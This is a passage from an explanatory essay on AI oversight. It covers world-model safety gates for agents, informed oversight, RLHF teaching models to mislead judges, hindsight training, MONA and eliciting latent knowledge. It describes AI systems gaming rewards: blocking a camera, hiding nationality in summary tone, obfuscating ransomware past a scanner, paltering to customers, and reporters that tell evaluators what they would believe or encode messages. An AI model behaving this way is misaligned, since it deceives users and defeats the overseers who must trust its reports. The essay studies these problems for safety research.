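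Giving the models a relevant tutorial raised the second figure to between 85 and 95 per cent. Mei and colleagues therefore built a world model that looks up tutorials before simulating. On one set of computer tasks, an agent that used it succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.2 per cent for the best alternative. The agent's success rate rose as the world model simulated up to about three steps ahead, then fell when it simulated further. Without tutorials, the rate began to fall after two steps. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that work in text, says that looking things up can reduce accumulating errors.

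A forecast three steps ahead may cover only three clicks, but some harms appear later. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that tidies up old log files, so that auditors later can't trace what happened. Their world model predicts long-term effects directly, without simulating the steps in between, to avoid accumulating errors. Zhao and colleagues compared this method with step-by-step simulation and found that neither was consistently better.

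### Whether agents use the forecasts

Better forecasts help only if the agent, or the software controlling it, uses them well. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, using agents that played simple games and controlled simulated robots. The "world model" was an exact copy of the game or simulation, so its forecasts had no errors. An agent crossing a frozen lake, for example, could check before taking a step whether it would drop the agent into a hole.

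Access to this copy lowered the average success rate of six of the nine models by 4 to 8 percentage points and raised it for only two, by 1 or 2 points. GPT-5 used the copy in about 21 per cent of tasks. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them and had the largest drop in success rate. Performance fell further when the researchers required agents to simulate before acting.

Qian and colleagues found that some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Others simulated only their first idea and took the result as confirmation, instead of comparing several. Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, though difficult tasks may have prompted more simulations.

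The models in that study are now old, but the newer agents that Zhao and colleagues tested had similar trouble. When forecasts were optional, the agents asked for a forecast in 25 to 47 per cent of office tasks. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but unsafe actions became safe ones at a recorded rate of at most 20 per cent. One agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report. The forecast gave a risk of zero, the agent filed the report, and the test's checker recorded a breach of an access rule.

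Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the forecasts to see whether the gate still improved safety. In four versions of the test, they removed the explanation, garbled it, or replaced it with irrelevant text or filler. With irrelevant text instead of the normal explanation, the Qwen agent's office safety score rose slightly, from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

The forecasts could still have made a difference. These four versions changed the explanation but kept the world model's verdict on whether the action was risky, so the gate could keep blocking risky actions. The result suggests that Qwen's safety gain came from blocking actions rather than from the explanation. The explanation probably helped the agent find another way to finish the job. For Gemini, removing the explanation, garbling it or replacing it with irrelevant text lowered both safety and completion.

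In a fifth version, the researchers reversed the verdict, so the gate blocked actions the world model classified as safe and allowed those it classified as risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

This is probably because most actions are harmless, so a reversed gate blocks most of what an agent tries to do. For example, an agent that can't open a confidential file can't publish it either. A safety score is therefore almost meaningless without a completion score. The result also doesn't show that reversed forecasts protect anyone, because a reversed gate would let the dangerous action through if it came first, like the Prisma command.

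Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecasts with the observed results of running each proposed action in a sandbox. Gemini's safety score was then 82.4, ten points higher than with ordinary forecasts, which suggests that poor forecasts had lowered its score. Qwen and GLM did about as well as before. All three still broke rules later in some runs.

A sandbox test covers only one action and the checks the researchers wrote, so these later violations don't prove that the agents ignored good evidence. An agent might copy customer records into a draft, which breaks no rule, then email the draft to a supplier several steps later.

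A household case shows how a correct forecast can fail to prevent a dangerous action. An agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulation had no way to switch the strip off, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model's second forecast still included the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action and the run failed its safety check.

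### Who judges the forecaster?

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing a world model that makes no mistakes on ordinary computer tasks. At each step, an agent proposed three actions and a language model judge chose one. Before the judge chose, the researchers ran each action in a copy of the computer and showed the judge real screenshots of the results up to three steps later.

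When the agent and judge also had a tutorial for the task, the screenshots produced no significant improvement. Without a tutorial, seeing two steps ahead raised the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Another AI model sorted 2,116 failed runs by cause. The most common problem was that the agent or judge couldn't tell whether the task was finished, even with the screenshots. The judges were fairly small models without special training, so a stronger judge might do better.

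Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, found that presenting the same forecasts differently could change how much they helped. They also trained a system to score actions directly, without predicting the next screen, and it did better than looking ahead with a world model. The system may have learned something about consequences, since its training examples show which actions people would choose. But a firm deciding whether a forecaster is worth its cost should compare it with a system that judges actions well without forecasts.

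A forecaster's mistakes may not be spread evenly over the actions an agent takes. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a system searching for the best action tends to favour actions whose results the world model predicts too optimistically. Sending rejected actions back to the agent can cause a similar problem. Suppose a world model misses one harmful action in five, and an agent keeps proposing harmful versions of the same action. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. Most agents will respond to a rejection by trying something safer, but an agent determined to finish the job might not.

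Using a second model to check the first, like adding a second critic of a plan, is useful only if the two are sufficiently independent, as Wang and colleagues warn.

Another proposal is to build a forecaster that has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this a "Scientist AI". It would estimate the probability that another system's action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a formula for this probability. Leaving out some details, it is

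P(harm | s, a, τ) = Σ_s′ P_τ(s′ | s, a) P(harm | s′)

Here a is the action, s′ is a possible next state and τ is a theory of how the world works. Nobody knows which theory is true. Suppose the forecaster gives 90 per cent probability to a theory on which the action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, and 10 per cent to a theory on which the chance is 40 per cent. The weighted average is about 4.1 per cent, so a gate with a 5 per cent threshold would allow the action. A more cautious gate would use the worst theory that is still reasonably plausible, and would block the action. The paper derives cautious limits of this kind, but whoever uses the method still has to define harm and so supply V.

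People can compare a forecast with what happens, which gives forecasters an important advantage over plans. An evaluator who doesn't understand how a world model works can still learn to rely on it, much as people rely on weather forecasts. Better forecasting can therefore close much of the gap between knowing an output and knowing its effects when those effects are common, quick and easy to see. For other effects, evaluators mostly end up asking whether the forecast is right instead of whether the action is safe. Even a perfect forecast of what a camera will show can leave out what happens out of view, which is one way to introduce the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

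A track record is also hard to build for rare disasters. By the statistical rule of three, an evaluator must see a forecaster catch about 300 harmful actions in a row to be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of them. Finding 300 takes about 6,000 actions if 5 per cent are harmful, but about 30 million if one in 100,000 is. Researchers can collect cases faster by simulating disasters, but they can simulate only the kinds they have thought of.

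## Training on expected or observed consequences

A guardrail can block a harmful action, but the agent may then propose another one like it. Training can change which actions the agent proposes. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces an output, and the training software gives it a score called the *reward*, then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Developers have to decide what each output's score measures. Suppose a chatbot advises people about rashes. The score could be based on an evaluator's opinion of the output, such as a user's rating straight after reading the advice. It could be based on a forecast, such as a doctor's estimate of how the rash will develop if the user follows the advice. Or it could be based on the outcome, such as the condition of the user's skin two weeks later.

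Training a chatbot on users' opinions of its medical advice overlaps in practice with training it on measured results, because it is hard to rate advice without some idea of what it will do. But the chatbot can increase its reward in different ways. It can improve a user's opinion just by sounding more confident, while improving the measured condition of the user's skin requires affecting either the skin or the measurement.

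*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, relies on opinions. People rate or compare outputs, and a second model, called the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model.

### Informed oversight

Let U(x, y) be the true value of acting on output y in response to input x, and let B(x, y) be the evaluator's estimate of that value. The developers want a high U but can only use B as the reward. Christiano calls the problem of making B good enough *informed oversight*, because the evaluator needs to know whatever the system knows that is relevant to U.

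Suppose a landlord asks an AI system what to do about a damp wall. The landlord thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the cause is condensation and a 5 per cent chance that it is a leaking gutter. If it is condensation, anti-mould paint is worth £800 after costs, and repairing the gutter wastes £400. If it is a leak, repairing the gutter is worth £600, while painting loses £3,000 because the wall rots behind the paint. The system has a photograph that shows the gutter leaking.

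| Output | B: the landlord's estimate | U: the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the wall | £610 | −£3,000 |
| Repair the gutter | −£350 | £600 |
| Repair the gutter, with the photograph attached | £600 | £600 |

A system that receives B as its reward will learn to recommend the paint. Attaching the photograph raises the landlord's estimate of the repair by £950, but the repair is still £10 behind the paint. This is because the landlord scores the advice by how well things seem likely to turn out, and the photograph is bad news about the house.

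Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a short page on a site about mathematics and AI safety, explains when rewarding B is as good as rewarding U. The estimate has to be good relative to what the system knows. One way to write this is

E_S[U(x, y) − B(x, y)] = c for every output y

where E_S is the average according to everything the system knows, and c is a constant. The evaluator can make large mistakes as long as the system can't predict which outputs they favour. In the landlord's case, the system can predict that B overrates the paint by £3,610 and is exactly right about the repair with the photograph.

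An evaluator can be smarter than the system and still fail this test. In one of Arbital's examples, the system fills in part of a sudoku, and its answer is good if somebody could complete the grid from there. The evaluator can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find a different solution, which doesn't show whether the system's numbers can work. The system can easily fix this by providing the completed grid.

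No such fix exists when an evaluator wants pictures of cats without hidden messages but can't tell which pictures contain them. A system could prove that a picture contains a message by revealing it, but it has no short proof that a picture is clean. The evaluator has to give pictures with and without messages the same score, so training doesn't discourage hidden messages. Seeing how the system made a picture would help if the evaluator could understand the process.

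Training also makes an evaluator's past record a poor guide to its future performance. Suppose an evaluator catches 180 of 200 flawed outputs. Training on its judgements makes the kinds of flaws it catches rarer. If training removed those flaws completely, the evaluator would catch none of the remaining ones, despite having caught 90% before. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of this effect in safety research done by AI agents, where optimisation would concentrate mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

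### What models learn from people's opinions

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. They trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each.

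After training, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. For the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30 to 48 per cent.

In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people usually tried two or three simple tests on each program. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests, failed harder ones and were more difficult to read.

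Other researchers often cited the study as evidence that standard training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found another explanation for much of the story result. The training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions no longer had an answer in the text. The reward model was not given the story, so it couldn't recognise a correct answer. When the answer was missing from the text, the model being trained could therefore raise its reward only by arguing better.

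Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, whose instructions had also been cut short in about a third of cases.

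In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defended the design as realistic, writing that many companies cut long inputs and that people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer. They are right about people's time, but an experiment in which the reward can't depend on the story shows what happens when the evaluator lacks the facts, and gives little evidence of how often evaluators lack them. The rerun suggests that training on a judge's opinion can work well when the judge has what it needs to recognise a correct answer.

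*When Your AIs Deceive You* also gives a mathematical argument that missing facts matter. It proves that RLHF can fail in two ways when evaluators see only part of the situation, and that one of these is deception.

### Ratings before and after a purchase

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop whose customers lacked facts by design. ("Bullshit" here means talk that is indifferent to the truth, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it.) A customer sees the prices of three products and asks an AI assistant which of them has a certain feature. The assistant sees a list of features, which may have missing entries. The researchers varied the list's entry for the cheapest product, then compared a small Llama model before and after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction.

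When the list showed that the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed the product had it 11.8 per cent of the time before training and 67.9 per cent after. When the list didn't show whether the product had the feature, such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the trained assistant's replies received the top satisfaction rating.

The assistant doesn't seem to have become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues also gave it multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities of its answers to estimate what it took to be true. Its claims to customers had come to match those estimates less closely.

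After training, the most harmful habit was *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. An evaluator who checked each sentence for accuracy would not have caught it. Paltering's estimated harm to customers' choices nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale.

The shop was an extreme case. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, training increased paltering and three other kinds of misleading language by only about 8 to 10 percentage points each. Another AI model labelled the language, and its labels matched those of the majority of human judges 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

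An earlier project by much the same team tried to fix the problem by changing when the evaluator gives the rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, trained assistants like this:

1. The assistant gives its advice.
2. A simulation produces plausible consequences of following it.
3. The evaluator rates the advice after seeing those consequences.
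4. The training software uses that rating as the reward.

In one example, a customer wants a screen with 8K resolution, and none of the three products has it. An assistant trained on immediate ratings says two of them do, while one trained on hindsight ratings says none does, presumably because a customer sold the wrong screen gives a bad rating once it arrives.

Hindsight training outperformed ordinary RLHF in simulations of three kinds of advisory work, with two different training methods. In an online study with real users, the assistants trained on hindsight helped people achieve their goals more often, left fewer with regrets and earned higher satisfaction, although all their training feedback had come from simulations. Liang and colleagues explain that a rating given afterwards depends much less than one given in advance on the customer's forecast, which the assistant can influence.

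The simulation still has to contain the right facts. The researchers had written the shop's product lists, so a simulated customer could discover that a screen wasn't 8K. The landlord's case is harder because a simulation based on the landlord's own beliefs would show the paint working 95 times out of 100. The AI system could run the simulation instead and include the leak, but then the landlord would depend on the system to do so. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may be inadequate when consequences develop through many stages.

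### Rewarding each step by its expected usefulness

Rewarding results creates a further problem when an agent takes many steps, because the agent can use early steps to make later ones score well. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, that aims to prevent reward hacking spread over several steps, even when the evaluator can't detect it.

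Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step t that maximises

r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces all the later terms with one estimate:

r^I_t + r^A_t

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the evaluator's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training then works as follows:

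1. The agent takes an action.
2. The evaluator scores its immediate result and estimates its future usefulness, without seeing what happens later.
3. The training software adjusts the weights using only those two numbers.
4. The agent takes its next action, and the reward for that action doesn't count towards the previous one.

The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the evaluator can see why each step is useful when the agent takes it. A step that leads to good results for reasons the evaluator doesn't understand gets no extra reward.

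In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming task in ordinary English. It first wrote ten tests for the program, and another language model scored them on whether they were valid and correct. It then wrote the program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. The model could cheat by writing correct tests that a faulty program would pass. For example, if the task is to recognise palindromes, it can write ten correct tests that all use palindromes, and a program that always answers "yes" will pass.

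Agents with ordinary training learned to write tests that all had the same answer. They earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests that played no part in training. Agents trained with MONA were scored the same way at each step, but the reward for the program no longer counted towards the tests. They earned less reward but wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training ten times with each method. They had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that it had room to improve, and they think this may have affected what it learned.

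Another experiment used a simple grid game in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points for each move. A camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a box going in. If the agent pushes something in front of the camera, the game continues after the first box and the agent can score twice.

Suppose the honest route takes 10 moves and the dishonest one takes 25. With γ equal to 1, the total reward is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 for the honest route and 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 for the dishonest one, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera immediately reduces the reward by 0.01, and an evaluator who wants one box in the hole sees no use in it. The agent trained with MONA didn't learn to block the camera.

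Farquhar and colleagues also tried settings in between, where rewards from the next few moves counted. The more moves they included, the more likely the agent was to block the camera. When they made the evaluator's estimates less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the job. Even with very inaccurate estimates, they could still find a setting in which the agent finished the job without blocking the camera.

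In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the game's released results and tried a more realistic evaluator. In the released data, the agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and did the job as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA and a perfect evaluator, it cheated 0 per cent of the time and did the job as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures come from the original researchers' training runs, so the check confirms what was published but is not an independent replication.

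A perfect evaluator isn't available outside a toy game, so Heath replaced it with simple statistical models trained on examples to predict whether a move would lead to honest play or cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it completed the task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that gets little done has few opportunities to cheat, and the agents behind a reversed gate were safe for much the same reason. We don't yet know whether longer training would make this agent competent, dishonest or both.

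### How outcomes get back into the reward

MONA works only if the evaluator's approval doesn't depend on what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with simulated loan applications. The task was first to rewrite an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then to accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time.

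With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh woman's finances favourably and expressed doubts about the English woman's, then accepted the first application and rejected the second. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. Agents trained with MONA didn't do this.

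The researchers then changed how they calculated approval. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and used the result of its decision as the approval, instead of asking a language model whether the summary looked useful. Each step still had its own reward, but the hidden signals came back because summaries that secretly revealed nationality led to better decisions.

Rewards can be based on pure forecasts, real outcomes, or something in between. An evaluator can approve only the steps they would know how to follow up themselves, which is very safe and very restrictive. They can also approve steps they expect the agent to use well, or ask better forecasters. A prediction market might forecast well, but its traders could notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward without telling anyone why. Simulating the whole task is closer to rewarding outcomes.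 Running it in the real world and rewarding the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Hindsight simulation is near the outcome end of this range, so the two research teams seem to give opposite advice. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the kind of misbehaviour each method addresses. MONA does nothing to prevent misbehaviour that takes a single reply, such as flattering a customer or inventing a feature. An agent trained with MONA still has a reason to mislead the evaluator about its current step. Hindsight can expose such a lie, but over many steps it can also reward an agent for arranging what the evaluator will see.

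A single step can also be dangerous. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the evaluator to judge accurately. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database and its backups with one command, so MONA would have discouraged that command only if the evaluator had known where the backups were.

### Strategies that nobody understands

In the second game of their 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, move 37, that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An evaluator who scored each move by how useful it looked would probably have given it a low score, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They still expect that the agent could become better than people at a task, because an evaluator can recognise many good steps they wouldn't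 have thought of themselves. How many of these steps an evaluator can recognise depends on whether people can judge plans they couldn't have made.

Surgeons began using ether as an anaesthetic in the 1840s without knowing how it made patients unconscious. Under a strict rule that allowed only treatments they understood, they would have had to refuse it. They could have approved it because earlier patients had woken up unharmed, but that is a judgement based on outcomes. An agent that knew it was being judged this way could earn approval by producing a good-looking record.

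AlphaGo could safely learn moves that nobody understood because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. Lean's kernel is a similarly exact check on proofs, so developers can reward a model for proofs that pass, however strange they look. In most other work, a strange strategy that scores well might be a discovery or might exploit a fault in the scoring, and people may be unable to tell which.

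Outcomes can also become known too late. For more than forty years, a training system that rewarded refrigerator designs for their measured results would have favoured CFCs, as engineers did, because nobody knew they damaged the ozone layer. And a system can learn from an observed outcome only if somebody lets it happen, which is acceptable for a deleted file in a sandbox but not for a catastrophe.

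Adding a monitor to an outcome-based reward may only teach the agent to evade the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for profit that discovers it can send ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. The developers penalise the agent whenever a scanner catches the code. The agent might stop sending ransomware, or it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner doesn't recognise it. The researchers compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

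The January 2025 MONA paper didn't recommend the method for the systems of the time, which could do only limited damage and whose reward hacking people could still detect and correct. It made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be intolerable. Agents now do far longer tasks with much less supervision, so more of their work probably falls under that exception. But the published tests of MONA used two-step tasks and a small grid world, so they are weak evidence about an agent that works for days.

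Developers who reward forecasts can still measure outcomes, as long as they keep the measurements out of training. In the programming experiment, the separate set of good tests revealed the cheating because no agent had been rewarded for passing them. Such measurements become less reliable the more developers use them to choose between agents. If a company trains twenty versions of an agent and releases the one with the best measured outcomes, it selects for whatever raises the measurement, including any trick that one version happened to learn.

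## When the system knows the consequences and the evaluator does not

A measurement can show an outcome that did not happen. Suppose a company rewards its security system whenever a camera shows the company's diamond in place the next morning. The system earns the reward if it stops thieves, but also if it lets them in and feeds the camera an old picture.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this example into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They asked how developers could train an AI system to report honestly what it knows about facts its evaluator can't observe. Researchers call this *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

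### The diamond and the camera

In the example, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and moving parts. The owner can watch through a camera but can't operate the machinery well enough to stop skilled robbers, so an AI system does it. The system chooses its actions like this:

1. It considers a possible sequence of actions.
2. A model called the *predictor* takes that sequence and the video so far, and predicts what the camera will show next.
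3. A person, or a model trained on people's judgements, scores the predicted video.
4. After trying many sequences, the system carries out the one with the best score.

The owner can therefore see both the system's output (a sequence of actions) and a forecast of what the camera will show. A short sequence is easy to follow, but a long one may be far too complicated, leaving the owner with only the predicted video of a diamond on a pedestal. The diamond might be there, or the robbers might have left a fake or tampered with the camera.

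Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might fool every camera, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to guard against the vault's own security system. People could also refuse to build systems that choose plans nobody understands, but the researchers worry that such systems will work so well that somebody builds them anyway.

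Instead, they suggest using the predictor's own calculations. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the robbers have left with the real one, some part of those calculations presumably reflects the tampering. So they add a component called the *reporter*, which has access to the calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" With an honest reporter, the owner could reject any plan that fooled the camera, without understanding how the trick worked.

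### Two reporters that agree in training

To see how training a reporter could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the owner both reason with a *Bayes net*. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with probabilities for each variable given its causes. Real AI systems are messier, but the researchers want a method that works for any kind of predictor, so it should at least work in this simple case.

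The two nets can have different variables. The predictor's net might have variables for what is at each point in the room and for the voltage on each wire. The owner's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

The owner and the predictor can therefore draw different conclusions from the same video. Suppose the owner thinks that robbers have a 10 per cent chance of getting the diamond, and that only one theft in 1,000 would leave a diamond on camera. If the predicted video shows a diamond, the owner's probability that robbers have stolen it is

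0.1 × 0.001 / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.01 per cent

The predictor's net includes the camera wire that one of the actions will disconnect, so it might put the probability at 99 per cent.

A reporter could base its answers on either net. Let q be the question, a the actions, v the predicted video and z everything the predictor has inferred. A *direct translator* computes

answer = T(z, q)

It finds the diamond in the predictor's net and expresses its location in the owner's terms. A *human simulator* computes

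answer = H(v, a, q)

The human simulator predicts what the owner would conclude from the video and the actions. In this case, it reports that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone.

Developers can train the reporter only on questions that people can answer. They might let a weak AI system run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and ask 1,000 questions about what happened. Suppose a stronger system then proposes 1,000 plans. Of these, 600 protect the diamond, 350 visibly lose it, and 50 lose it while the camera still shows a diamond.

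| Questions | Number | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy training questions | 1,000 | 1,000 correct | 1,000 correct |
| Later plans, camera accurate | 950 | 950 correct | 950 correct |
| Later plans, camera misleading | 50 | 50 correct | 0 correct |

The training results don't show which reporter the developers have. The direct translator and the human simulator were both certain to answer all 1,000 questions correctly, so by Bayes' rule someone who thought them equally likely before training should still think so afterwards. If people had mislabelled five of the training questions, training would have favoured the human simulator, because it would have matched all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 995.

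The human simulator approves 650 of the later plans, and an owner who picked one of them at random would lose the diamond about 8 per cent of the time. But the system looks for the plan with the best score. A fake can show a perfect diamond all night, while genuine footage may contain a worrying shadow, so the system might choose to tamper nearly every time.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues search for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" tries to describe a possible predictor for which the method would produce a dishonest reporter. They reject a method after one plausible counterexample because they fear methods that work on present systems could fail suddenly on stronger ones. This procedure is good at showing what a method can't guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the method would fail.

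One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, so training should discourage the imitation.

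But training wouldn't discourage a reporter that imitated a better observer who checked all 100 weaknesses, because that reporter would answer every training question correctly. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody knows, such as an unfamiliar way of corrupting a computer's memory.

The builder might respond by using AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. Their counterexample is that training can produce a network that predicts well without producing any explanation, and an explanation that people can follow may take far more computing power. For example, predicting a protein's shape may take much less computation than explaining why it folds that way. A developer with enough computing power to train the predictor might not have enough to work out the science. The reporter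 could then imitate people who had learned only as much as the available computing power allowed.

In early 2022, the researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, invited proposals from the public. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, although it had found a counterexample to every winning idea.

One winner, Sam Marks, proposed that a reporter's answers shouldn't change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. For example, a robber might hide a theft by putting a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. Putting up the screen takes one second in the first theft, and half as long each time after that. By the tenth theft, it takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, so a direct translator describes them in almost the same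 way. A human simulator reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond. Developers could penalise that sudden change.

To do so, they need a way to measure how much the world has changed. The obvious measure, how much the predictor's internal state has changed, can fail. A predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, and adding the word "not" to one of them would barely change the list but greatly change what it describes. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly, and it would receive the penalty.

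Another prize-winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with a task, since true information is usually more useful than a guess about what people think. The counterexample is a reporter that uses its answers as a code. If people asked about something they couldn't check, such as events on the far side of the moon, it could invent details that carried a message to the other system.

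### A theorem about feedback

Friedl and colleagues replaced this sort of argument with a mathematical proof. They begin by separating truthfulness from honesty. Let Y be the fact that somebody asks about and D the system's answer. The answer is *truthful* if D = Y. It is *honest* if, given what the system has observed, D is the value that the system itself considers most probable:

P_A(Y = D | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = y | observations) for every possible value y

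Here P_A is the probability according to the system's own model of the world.

Their example is a football referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time. When the linesmen are wrong and the referee repeats their report, the referee is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but overrules them because of a belief that they have taken bribes. That referee is also honest, but is wrong because of rejecting accurate reports.

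Developers usually can't see what a system believes, so they can't reward honesty directly. Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which rewarding true answers would work equally well. If the system's observations are enough to determine the answer and the system is capable enough, its best guess is always correct, so the honest answers are exactly the true ones. But rewarding true answers still requires someone to know which ones are true.

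Theorem 5.1 deals with evaluators who make mistakes that a system can learn to predict. Friedl and colleagues consider a system that judges whether code is correct and learns from an engineer's labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 programs contain the wrap-around fault in the averaging function, which this engineer always overlooks. A system that tells the truth matches 980 labels, while a system that predicts the engineer's opinion matches all 1,000.

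The theorem covers any system that is "robustly capable", meaning it earns the highest possible reward however the circumstances change. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every such system is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. As in informed oversight, mistakes the system can't predict do less damage.

Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result. Suppose the engineer labels every training program correctly but would miss subtle faults deliberately hidden in other programs. A system that reports whether code is correct and one that reports what the engineer would say both earn full reward in training. If the training method doesn't favor one full-reward system over another, it may produce either, so developers can't be certain of getting an honest one.

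This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the dishonest system is, so the chance could be one in two or one in a million. The result also depends mostly on the condition that the method has no preference between systems that earn full reward. Given two such systems, it follows almost immediately that either could emerge.

Training methods favor some solutions over others. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so it matters which reporter is simpler. A human simulator needs a working model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. If the concepts are similar, the dictionary could be short, and the honest reporter could be the simpler one.

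The Alignment Research Center worries that for stronger predictors with stranger concepts, the dictionary might be longer than a model of a person. One prize-winning proposal was to start with a weak predictor and an honest reporter, then strengthen the predictor in small steps, changing the reporter only slightly each time. The counterexample is a predictor that at some point adds an entirely new way of predicting the world. The reporter then needs a new dictionary all at once, and simulating a person may be easier than learning one.

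Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that an answer affects the world only through the reward. This is doubtful for the vault, where answering "no" can stop a plan. The whole framework assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both.

Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution, but their impossibility result covers only training that depends on a system's behavior. It leaves open methods that use what happens inside the system.

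### Looking inside the model

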